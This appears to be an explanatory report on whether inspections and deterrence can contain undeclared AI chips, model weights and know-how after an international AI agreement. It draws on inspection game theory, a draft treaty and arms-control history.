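# Containing unverified AI capabilities under partial inspection and deterrence

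## What can remain hidden after an AI agreement

Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and let inspectors check compliance. Under such an agreement, even if inspectors have visited every site that a state declared (reported to the inspecting body) and found no violation, the state may still have computer chips in a building they have not visited, or a copy of a model that it promised to delete. Inspectors cannot rule this out, however many sites they visit without finding a violation.

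A state's residual capability is whatever it still holds, undeclared and unverified, after an agreement has limited or dismantled the rest. It is unclear whether inspections and the threat of punishment can keep a residual capability in check when the other parties don't know its size or even whether it exists. As of December 2026, no AI agreement with inspections exists. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue in September, but it has no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The limited evidence available comes from formal models, past arms control cases, measurements of what outsiders can detect, and early technical tests.

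### Chips, training and weights

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets these weights during training. It runs through a huge body of text or other data and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs improve. Developers distinguish pre-training, which produces a general model from scratch, from post-training, which modifies an existing model. Using a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

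Training and inference both use compute, or processing power, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Both run on specialised chips, and a common measure of this hardware is the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent matches the performance of one H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Developers install such chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power, cooling and fast connections that let many chips work on one training run.

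The size of a hidden stock of AI chips matters at least as much as its existence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, calculate that 16 H100s need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP and about two years for one of 10²⁴. They assume 8-bit precision and half of the chips' theoretical speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in twelve days, and 10,000 would finish it in little more than a day.

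### Four kinds of residual capability

The most tangible kind of hidden capability is a stock of undeclared chips. Inspectors in the right building can recognise AI hardware by sight, count it, and watch it being destroyed. Finding the building is harder, because the further a data centre falls below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the more it looks like any other commercial property. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore trust chip tracking more than searches for secret data centres. Few companies make AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory onwards.

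Chips that companies sold before the agreement began may also remain hidden. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat old and new chips as separate problems. If the tracking of new chips works, states need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement starts, since none can be added to the hidden stock afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips will still matter once new, monitored ones outnumber them. They seem right, because what a violator can do depends on how many unmonitored chips it has, regardless of their share of the world's total.

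Forbidden work can be hidden on declared chips, because an inspector who looks at a rack of chips cannot tell whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. But inspectors can count chip-hours. In the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check the register, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run. Forbidden work is not an object that can be destroyed, but inspectors can have the power cut to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable last resort, though it does not remove any model or insight that the work has already produced.

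Scher and colleagues think it is far easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing model is not doing something dangerous, such as research towards a more capable successor. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this difficulty to matter much, but they expected monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, the more models advanced before an agreement took effect.

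Stored or copied weights leave almost no physical trace. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on one ordinary disk. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside that a disk holds such a file, and they cannot count the copies, because copies are easy to make and work as well as the original. A state can delete a model in front of witnesses, but the witnesses learn only that one copy is gone. The best chance to control weights is before anyone copies them, and Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep weights from leaving a data centre, together with close monitoring of the site.

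Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone could download the weights of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues conclude that states cannot feasibly stop people from using them. States can stop large modifications, because extensive post-training takes a lot of chips.

Knowledge of methods can also remain hidden. It includes how to design a model, prepare its data, train it with less compute, or spread a training run over distant sites. This knowledge is in publications, code and people's heads. Nobody can destroy it, and the closest way to measure it is to count the people who have it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. They added up the named contributors to six well-known models, for a total of 2,708, and allowed for companies that publish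 no such lists. The group critical to the most advanced models may number only in the hundreds, while millions or tens of millions of people have some basic technical knowledge. Interviews and employment records would help inspectors keep track of the known specialists. Intelligence services would probably notice a large project, but they might miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

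A violator needs chips to run hidden weights or to test a researcher's idea for more efficient training. Proposals concentrate on chips because they are the only one of these ingredients that inspectors can count and states can take away, even though weights and knowledge are harder to eliminate. But how many hidden chips an agreement can tolerate depends on the weights and knowledge a violator can combine with them, and inspectors can't measure either with any confidence.

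### Containment and elimination

Elimination means finding a residual capability and destroying it, with enough proof to convince the other parties. For chips this is possible in principle. For weights and knowledge it is not, so a state that insists on elimination before it signs is asking for something that no inspector can deliver. Containment is the more modest aim of keeping a state from enlarging or using a residual capability that nobody has found or destroyed. (AI researchers also use the word for confining an AI system inside a secure computer, which is a separate problem.)

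Suppose a state kept back 2,000 H100s on the day the agreement began. Containment works if the state cannot add to them and leaves them idle because using them looks too risky or too unlikely to bring a benefit. It fails if the state achieves a breakout, which means turning the chips into a usable advantage, openly or in secret, faster than others can respond. The other parties therefore need timely detection, which means noticing a violation early enough to act before the violator has what it wants, but they do not strictly need to find the chips. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Much of the warning for a stock of that size would therefore have to come before the run begins, from purchases, building work or people who talk.

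Whether unverified AI capabilities can be contained may depend on inspectors' access, states' incentives and how detectable the capabilities are. Access will almost certainly be partial, so inspectors will see some sites, records or activities and be unable to rule out others. A complying state still has reasons to refuse a visit if it has ordinary military secrets to protect, so a refusal is hard to interpret. Detectability depends largely on physical traces. Ten thousand H100s draw about ten megawatts around the clock, which makes them easier to detect than model weights stored on an unplugged disk.

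A violator's incentives include what it hopes to gain as well as what it fears. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, where a state holds back because discovery would bring severe penalties, from deterrence by denial, where it holds back because the violation would probably fail. Punishment depends heavily on detection, because even a severe penalty does little to deter a government that expects nobody to find out. Good sensors likewise achieve little if the other states would not act on a finding.

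### A draft agreement as a concrete case

The draft by Scher and colleagues puts all of this into one treaty text. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to make it safe. The draft is strict because they therefore hold that not even one violator, anywhere, may succeed, whereas parties to an ordinary arms control treaty can often tolerate a small violation.

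The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its initial Executive Council. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and so would post-training above 10²³ FLOP on an existing model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. These limits are best guesses. The upper limit is slightly below the scale of leading models in 2025, and models at that level were not expected to be dangerous, which leaves some room for error. A state that slightly exceeded that limit would have broken the agreement but not yet achieved a breakout.

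Within 120 days, each state would have to bring every set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

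The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits because it keeps lawful unmonitored hardware so small that an illegal training run on it would take two years. But holdings just above the threshold would be hard to detect. According to the paper, it is unclear whether anyone could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and the search would probably become quite difficult below 100. The draft therefore prohibits a wide range of holdings that inspectors might well miss, and a residual stock of chips would most likely fall in that range.

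Limits on compute alone would not work for long, because better algorithms let smaller training runs produce stronger models. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose training much more effective or much cheaper, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Each state would penalise banned research at home. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in selected organisations. The paper presents the research restrictions as unappealing but unavoidable, and acknowledges that checking compliance would take continuing effort and repeated adjustment. Of all the draft's provisions, the research ban is probably the hardest for inspectors to verify.

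The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. A state would have to open a site within 24 hours of the Council's call, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Council decides by consensus and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. A veto would raise the other's suspicions, and it would have further sources of information. Both countries would run independent verification efforts with access to everything the coalition's technical body collects, and whistleblowers could claim protection and asylum.

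A party with a concern would first ask for clarification, due within five days. If the Council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review such an action afterwards but would not have to approve it first. No one would need to prove intent, because unauthorised development beyond the training limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. Because the Council's findings would also require consensus, enforcement between the United States and China would depend on what each was willing to do alone.

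The draft also includes incentives to join and stay in the agreement. Only parties could own or make AI chips in large numbers, and they would do so under supervision. A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters.

Scher and colleagues believe that all this would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if states implemented it at the time of writing, November 2025. They add that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could undermine it, and that the political will for it does not exist. This is an informed judgement by people who want such a treaty, and nobody has tested the whole regime against a state determined to cheat. As a compromise, they leave existing chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, and accept that a government that openly broke the agreement might then move fast.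 If states scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They also acknowledge that the success of covert projects is hard to predict. Leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

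## Formal models of inspection and penalty

A government deciding whether to hide chips must weigh what it would gain by succeeding against what it would lose if caught. Game theorists have modelled this choice since the 1960s, at first for nuclear arms control. Their models help work out how good inspection must be to deter a violation at a given penalty, and how heavy the penalty must be at a given chance of detection, though they cannot predict how a real government will behave.

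### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a hidden violation is worth g to the violator if it succeeds. If other states catch it in time, the violator loses that gain and also suffers a cost c, which may include sanctions, sabotage and the lost benefits of the agreement. Let p be the chance that they catch it in time, and let compliance be worth zero. A violator then expects (1 − p)g − pc. Cheating does not pay when this is negative, that is, when

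p > g/(g + c).

If the penalty equals the gain, other states must catch more than half of all violations to deter them. If the penalty is four times the gain, they must catch more than one in five. For a known chance of detection p and gain g, the penalty c must exceed g(1 − p)/p.

The condition is hard to meet when g is large. With a penalty of 1, a gain of 1 requires a detection chance of 50%, a gain of 9 requires 90%, and a gain of 99 requires 99%. If an AI lead would let one state dictate terms to all the others, a government might see g as almost unlimited. Penalties are limited, since other states can cut off a country's trade only once. The required chance of detection would then approach certainty, which partial inspection cannot provide.

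But g also depends on whether the hidden project would work. If a project with a prize worth 9 has only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding when undetected, the expected gain is 0.9 and the required detection chance falls from 90% to 47%. This is deterrence by denial. Keeping a hidden stock small therefore helps even if inspectors never find it.

A violator's loss if caught may also be unusually large. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race to superintelligence, points out that the more a state values cooperating over racing, the less confidence it needs in its rival's compliance. It argues that such a race would be so dangerous for everyone that verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation. In the terms used here, if discovering a violation restarted the race, the violator would suffer from it too, which raises c.

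### Detection in time

A longer project is more likely to be discovered before it finishes. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5% each month, independent of earlier months. The chance of discovering a six-month project before it finishes is then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. For a 24-month project, it is about 71%.

| Length of the hidden project | Chance of discovery before it ends | Penalty must exceed |
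|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 2% | 49 times the gain |
| 6 months | 27% | 2.8 times the gain |
| 12 months | 46% | 1.2 times the gain |
| 24 months | 71% | 0.4 times the gain |

At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assumed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 12 days on 1,000 H100s and roughly 24 months on 16 H100s. Their 16-chip threshold therefore looks sensible, since even weak monitoring has a fair chance of catching a two-year project. The comparison slightly understates inspectors' chances of finding the larger cluster, because a thousand chips are easier to notice than sixteen and a state would also have to hide them before and after the run.

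Slow responses mainly help violators with short projects. If other states need three months to respond, they have to discover a six-month project in its first three months to act before it ends. The chance of that is only 14%, so the penalty must exceed six times the gain to deter the violation. For a 24-month project, the same delay raises the required penalty only from 0.4 to about 0.5 times the gain.

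The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, has long worked with a similar idea. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) take the aim of deterring violations "by the risk of early detection" from a 1972 IAEA text and describe different ways to model "early". In some models, the inspector's loss grows with the time between the start of a violation and its detection. Rothenstein and Zamir, in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that this growth is linear. In other models, detection no longer counts after a critical time. A critical time seems to fit a hidden training run better, because once the run has finished, the violator can copy the weights and store them elsewhere.

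The assumption of a steady 5% monthly chance of discovery may be too optimistic. Suppose that inspectors' methods find projects in half of all hiding places, at a rate of 10% a month, and never work in the other half. A new project still faces a 5% chance of discovery in its first month. But over 24 months the chance is 46%, compared with 71% at the steady rate, and it stays below 50% however long the project lasts. The penalty for a 24-month project then has to exceed 1.2 times the gain. Years without a discovery are weak evidence of compliance if the inspectors' methods might be unable to find the project.

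### Few inspections and many opportunities

So far p has been a fixed number, but in practice inspectors choose when to visit and a violator chooses when to cheat, each anticipating the other's choice. Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler, but note that Dresher proposed it for checking possible violations of arms control treaties.

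In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The violator can count the inspections and wants to cheat once. An inspection in the same period as the violation always finds it.

In a simple model with two periods and one inspection, the violator gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 by complying. If the inspector always came in the same period, the violator would cheat in the other. Both therefore have to randomise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with probability 1/3. A violator who cheats in the first period then succeeds two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average gain of 1/3. A violator who waits can cheat safely in the second period if the inspection has already been used, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the inspector is certain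 to come in the second period, so the violator complies. The average gain is again 1/3, so the violator can't do better by changing the timing.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved the game for any number of periods and inspections. With n periods, m inspections and a penalty of b times the gain, a violator who wants to cheat once can expect this share of the full gain:

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)],

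where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. For three inspections in twelve months, the share is 75% if discovery merely ends the violation, 55% if the penalty equals the gain, and 5% if the penalty is ten times the gain. It never reaches zero while there are fewer inspections than periods, because a patient violator may see the inspector run out of visits.

Under any treaty with a fixed quota of inspections, a state knows it can't be inspected again once the quota is used up, until the quota renews. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, allows at most 20 challenge inspections of a state each year. A state that had received all 20 by October would know that no more could come before January, though satellites or informants could still detect a violation. Inspectors can avoid this problem by always keeping one inspection in reserve, but they would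 then carry out fewer inspections.

Von Stengel also allowed for several violations with different rewards, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material that become most valuable when the thief has enough for a bomb. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so inspectors can follow it without knowing that number, which they normally don't. But von Stengel proved that this holds only if the penalty at each stage is proportional to the reward at that stage. States would probably struggle to make the penalty for the last, decisive step in an AI project so much heavier than the penalty for the first.

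Maschler added that a caught violation is worse than compliance for both sides, including the inspector, for whom it means that the regime has failed. He also showed that the inspector gains by committing to a policy in advance. Without commitment, an inspector who expected the other side to comply would save the visit for later, and the other side would then gain by cheating. In equilibrium it therefore cheats some of the time. If the inspector can announce the probability of a visit and is bound to keep to it, the other side complies as long as inspections remain, even though the probability is the same as without commitment. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this inspector leadership in their survey *Inspection games*. The inspector announces only the probabilities, because a violator who knew the dates would avoid them.

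An inspecting body can credibly promise a given inspection rate only if it controls its own inspections. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China could each veto challenge inspections on their own territory, so an announced rate would not be credible for the two states that matter most.

*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) examines agreements between countries with imperfect verification and no outside enforcer. Wittman found several paradoxes, one of which is that countries use better verification technology less often. The reason is that fewer inspections are enough to deter violations when the technology is better. Suppose deterrence requires a 40% chance of detection in each period, given the gain from a violation and the penalty for it. If a visit finds an existing violation 50% of the time, inspectors must visit in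 80% of periods. If better equipment raises the success rate of a visit to 80%, they need to visit in only 50% of periods. Both schedules give the same chance of detection, so the number of inspections is a poor measure of how well a regime deters. If a visit finds an existing violation less than 40% of the time, even visiting in every period will not deter.

### False alarms

Dresher's model assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state, but real inspectors sometimes do. False accusations weaken deterrence because complying no longer guarantees that a state will avoid punishment. If inspectors catch a violator with probability p and a complying state is penalized with probability f, the penalty must exceed g(1 − p)/(p − f) to deter violation, where g is the gain from an undetected violation. With a 50% chance of catching a violator and no false alarms, the penalty only has to exceed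 the gain. It has to exceed 1.25 times the gain if the chance of a false alarm is 10%, and five times the gain if it is 40%. If inspectors accuse innocent states as often as guilty ones, no penalty deters violation.

This calculation needs only two numbers, the overall chances of a false alarm and of a missed violation, because it ignores timing. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) likewise treats these as sufficient for choosing the inspector's test when time plays no role. Inspectors can usually lower one only by raising the other. For example, if they treat every unexplained building as a hidden data centre, they will miss few data centres but wrongly accuse many warehouse owners.

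O'Neill, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argues that a better verification system can produce more ambiguous evidence. To illustrate O'Neill's logic with invented figures, suppose a poor system catches 50% of violators and wrongly accuses 10% of complying states. If 30% of states cheat under it, about 68% of its alarms are correct. A better system catches 80% of violators and wrongly accuses 5% of complying states. If it deters so well that only 2% of states cheat, about 25% of its alarms are correct. The better system raises fewer false alarms overall, but a government that receives an alarm has more reason to doubt it. Most alarms in a successful AI agreement might therefore be false, which would make it harder to decide on severe punishment. A mistaken accusation could have far worse effects if the response were sabotage or force.

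### Lower limits and more inspection

How much a violation matters depends on its size relative to what others have. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer who wrote the foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), argued that states need more inspection the further they disarm. The graph of this argument, with inspection rising as permitted weapons fall, became known as the Wiesner curve.

Suppose a state hides 50 nuclear warheads. If each side may keep 1,000, the hidden stock adds 5% to the violator's arsenal. If each side may keep 50, it doubles the arsenal, and if each side has promised to keep none, the violator has a monopoly. In the deterrence condition, let the gain be the hidden stock divided by the permitted stock, and let the penalty be 1. The required chance of detection is then about 5% in the first case, 50% in the second and close to certainty in the third.

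Inspectors also have to look at the right things. In a Cold War study of arms inspection, Finkelstein asked whether to inspect disarmament or armaments. Inspectors who watch a state destroy 950 warheads learn nothing about 50 that it never declared, and those 50 matter more once the others are gone.

Whether the argument applies to AI depends on why a hidden capability is dangerous. If the danger is that one state gains a lead over others, Wiesner's reasoning applies directly. A secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be unremarkable in a world without limits, but under a ceiling of 10²⁴ it could produce a model that no law-abiding state can match. If the danger is that someone builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, a lower ceiling does not make hidden chips more dangerous, and it may keep researchers from learning how to use them better.

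A complete ban also spares inspectors from counting, since any prohibited object proves a violation. So the need for inspection may not rise as smoothly as the curve suggests. Ifft, in a working paper on nuclear verification, thinks nobody can say in the abstract how good is "good enough", and expects the answer to become clearer only as states gain experience with very low numbers of weapons, but no such experience exists for AI.

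### After detection

All of these calculations assume that a violator who is caught will be punished. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, thought that too many people took this for granted. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator fears consequences that outweigh the gains. He made the point for a wider public in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", where he acknowledged that finding violations was important but insisted that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

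Iklé examined four responses to a violation: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. World opinion does little harm to a determined government. Restoration may remove the violator's advantage, but it punishes the violator only if the violator prefers the agreement to the situation that preceded it. For an AI agreement, restoration would mean that the other states resume development, and the violator might by then have a head start.

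The deterrence condition can include Iklé's point by adding r, the chance that other states respond effectively after they detect a violation. Suppose the violator keeps its gain if they don't. Deterrence then works only when p × r exceeds g/(g + c). For the 24-month project, a 50% chance of a response cuts the effective chance of punishment from 71% to 35% and raises the minimum penalty from 0.4 to 1.8 times the gain. Better sensors can't raise r, and may lower it if governments respond less readily to the kind of ambiguous evidence that O'Neill describes.

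How to respond once a violation is detected is the fundamental question of arms control compliance, according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001). Existing institutions keep detection and punishment separate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA refers apparent non-compliance to states, which then decide how to respond. Their decision depends on more than the evidence. A book on verification from the Stockholm institute SIPRI describes verification as only a small part of the political relationship between states, and warns that détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. A penalty that seemed certain when the parties signed may therefore be unlikely ten years later, or the reverse.

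### Unknown motives and divided governments

In Avenhaus and Krieger's monograph, if inspectors simply want to find a violation as early as possible, their best strategy depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. To analyse whether the threat of detection deters violations, they also need figures for how both sides value the possible outcomes. These figures are harder to obtain, because an inspectorate can measure how often its equipment works but has to guess what a violation is worth to a foreign government.

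Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, drops the usual assumption that both sides know how much a rival values success and fears the penalty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival values success as much as it fears the penalty, and a 10% chance that it values success nine times as much. A detection chance slightly above 50% deters the more likely rival, but deterring both requires one above 90%. Weissenberger mentions an earlier ad hoc remedy of maximising "excess deterrence", in effect a safety margin. This is sensible where extra inspection is cheap. But if an AI lead could be decisive, the margin has to be large enough to deter rivals who value success extremely highly, and partial inspection may not be able to provide it.

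Deterrence also depends on how likely the violator thinks discovery is. If a government thinks the monthly chance of discovery is 1% when it is really 5%, it will expect only a 6% chance that its six-month project will be found, and the penalty would have to be 16 times the gain to deter it. States can correct this mistake by demonstrating what their sensors can do, but doing so may also teach a violator how to avoid them.

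Most models also treat each state as a single actor, although the people who start a hidden project may not be the ones who would suffer for it. A laboratory director might expect promotion if the project succeeds, while sanctions would fall on exporters who have never heard of it. A penalty on the whole country is therefore poorly targeted at a small group with its own aims. But a divided government can also make a project harder to hide, because an official who stands to lose from sanctions has a reason to disclose it. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

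### Models of an AI agreement

A few recent papers apply this reasoning to AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model in which states weigh the value of winning an AI race against the risk of catastrophe. It considers which type of agreement would least improve the odds of the first state to defect, and favours one with near-real-time verification because a defector would then have to complete any decisive action very quickly, perhaps within hours. Such verification covers only chips that carry the monitoring hardware, so it would miss a stock hidden before the agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses game theory to model how a leading state might reassure a rival that fears it enough to attack, but does not model inspections.

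The most detailed model of inspection is in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause AI development for 36 months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because much of its earlier progress came from absorbing the leader's advances, and fewer of these remain to absorb as it catches up. Computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so a secret project that starts later is faster. After 24 months of compliance, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, although the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed.

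Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for mutual compliance, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If a country discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries return to the open race. Compared with compliance, a successful violator gains 0.7 and a caught one loses 1.5. Under the deterrence condition, a 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%, chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, although Gan points out that a state that did cheat at this threshold would still succeed 68% of the time.

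Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from cooperating. As the time available for a response shrinks, inspectors need to make discoveries at a faster rate, and the cost rises. In the main example it exceeds the gain from cooperation after 18.9 months. Gan then varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
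|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never supportable |
| A response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power, still six months behind | never supportable |

The direction of the effects is more informative than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them, so the dates have no value as forecasts. Countries that are nearly equal have less time to respond, so they need more monitoring than a clear leader and follower. A follower with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much,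 these two countries could at least begin an agreement.

The model also casts some doubt on the optimism of *The Manhattan Trap*. In the main example, the leader responds to a breakout by racing because racing is worth more to it than waiting. Gan repeated the analysis with the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race from the start of the pause leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. At those risks, the leader would rather fall behind than race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. A more dangerous race makes cooperation more valuable, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, but it also makes this punishment harder to carry out, so states would need a penalty other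 than joining the race.

The model is probably too favourable to agreement because it assumes that every finding is true and public, that each country acts as one decision-maker, and that monitoring costs money but reveals no military secrets. Gan's definition of a successful breakout has the opposite effect. It requires only that the follower overtake the frozen leader, yet in the same calibration the leader still reaches the most advanced level first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. A follower that cares only about finishing first would then gain nothing from cheating.

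Finally, the response time shrinks only if both countries can keep adding chips during the pause. If an agreement also stopped the growth of the follower's computing power, the follower's catch-up time in the model would no longer shrink during the pause. It would also be longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes growth while the follower catches up. Gan finds that just halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the time to 13.3 months.

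## Threats of sabotage and force against a suspected programme

The models of inspection assume that other states penalise a violator after catching it. Governments sometimes threaten force earlier, when they only suspect a rival of running a forbidden programme, and some writers want to restrain AI development with threats of sabotage. Such a threat might restrain a capability that inspectors never find. But the government making the threat may be accusing an innocent state, and may not know where to strike.

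### Why a state might leave its strength in doubt

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) explains why an unarmed state might refuse inspections even if it fears an attack over weapons it doesn't have. In the paper's model, a strong state known to be armed faces a weak state that has no advanced weapons but can pay to try to develop them. The strong state cannot see whether the weak state tries or whether it succeeds. The weak state then chooses whether to admit inspectors, who are assumed to cost little and never make mistakes, after which the strong state decides whether to attack.

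The weak state does not know whether the strong state is a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks if it thinks the weak state is unarmed. The strong state does not know whether the weak state's leader is "crazy", for instance willing to share the weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find a state's weapons but cannot establish what its leader intends. An armed state may keep inspectors out too, because a strong state that learned of the weapons might conclude that the leader is dangerous.

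If inspectors always reveal the truth, opportunists attack whenever the weak state is unarmed, so the state has a strong reason to arm. Without inspections, some opportunists hold back because the state might be armed. This "deterrence by doubt" substitutes for weapons and costs less, so the state is less likely to build them.

Suppose the weak state loses 3 by trying to arm and succeeds half the time. It loses 12 if it is attacked unarmed and 2 if it is attacked armed. The strong state is an opportunist with probability 60%, a dove with probability 30% and a hawk with probability 10%. If inspectors reveal everything, the chance of attack is 70% for an unarmed state and 10% for an armed one, so weapons cut the expected loss from 8.4 to 0.2. Since an attempt succeeds half the time, it reduces the expected loss by 4.1 on average. This is more than the 3 lost by trying, so the weak state tries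 to arm. Secret weapons deter nobody and only reduce the loss from an attack, by 10. Trying to arm in secret is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 60%.

Doubt about its weapons does not necessarily make the weak state safer. If opportunists range evenly from reluctant to eager, the model with these numbers predicts an attack 60% of the time without inspections and 40% with them. Without inspections, some opportunists attack an armed state they would have left alone if inspectors had told them about its weapons.

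Whether the strong state gains from ambiguity depends mainly on how expensive the weapons are. If they are very expensive, the weak state would not arm even under inspection, and the usual argument for inspection holds. If they are cheap, the weak state will probably arm with or without inspection, and at least some opportunists want to know whether it has succeeded. At intermediate costs, ambiguity can deter enough arming that every type of strong state benefits.

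The argument applies only partly to AI. Hidden chips cannot repel an attack, so a rumour of them protects a state less than a rumour of a bomb would, though a finished model that could run damaging cyberattacks might deter one. A state that has agreed to inspections also cannot refuse them without breaking the agreement. But it could give inspectors so little access that some doubt remains, even if it is hiding nothing.

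### Attacks without proof

The strong state in this model attacks because it sees an easy victim. Fear of a rival's growing strength can also lead to war, and in that case secrecy does more harm. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study a state that can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power, and a rival that can attack before the weapons are ready. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapons and present them as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

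The investment also has to be worth making. In the notation of Debs and Monteiro, its effect is too small to justify the cost if

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k,

where k is the cost, w(1) and w(0) are what the state could expect from a war with and without the new weapons, and δ discounts a benefit that arrives later.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how attacks without evidence arise. Suppose starting a hidden programme lowers a state's payoff by 0.75, completing it adds 4, and being attacked subtracts 2 whether or not the state has a programme. The rival detects half of all programmes and attacks whenever it does. If the rival never attacked without evidence, a programme would gain the state 0.25 on average, so the state would always start one. The state would have no reason to start one if the rival always attacked. In equilibrium, the rival attacks in a quarter of the cases where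 it has detected nothing.

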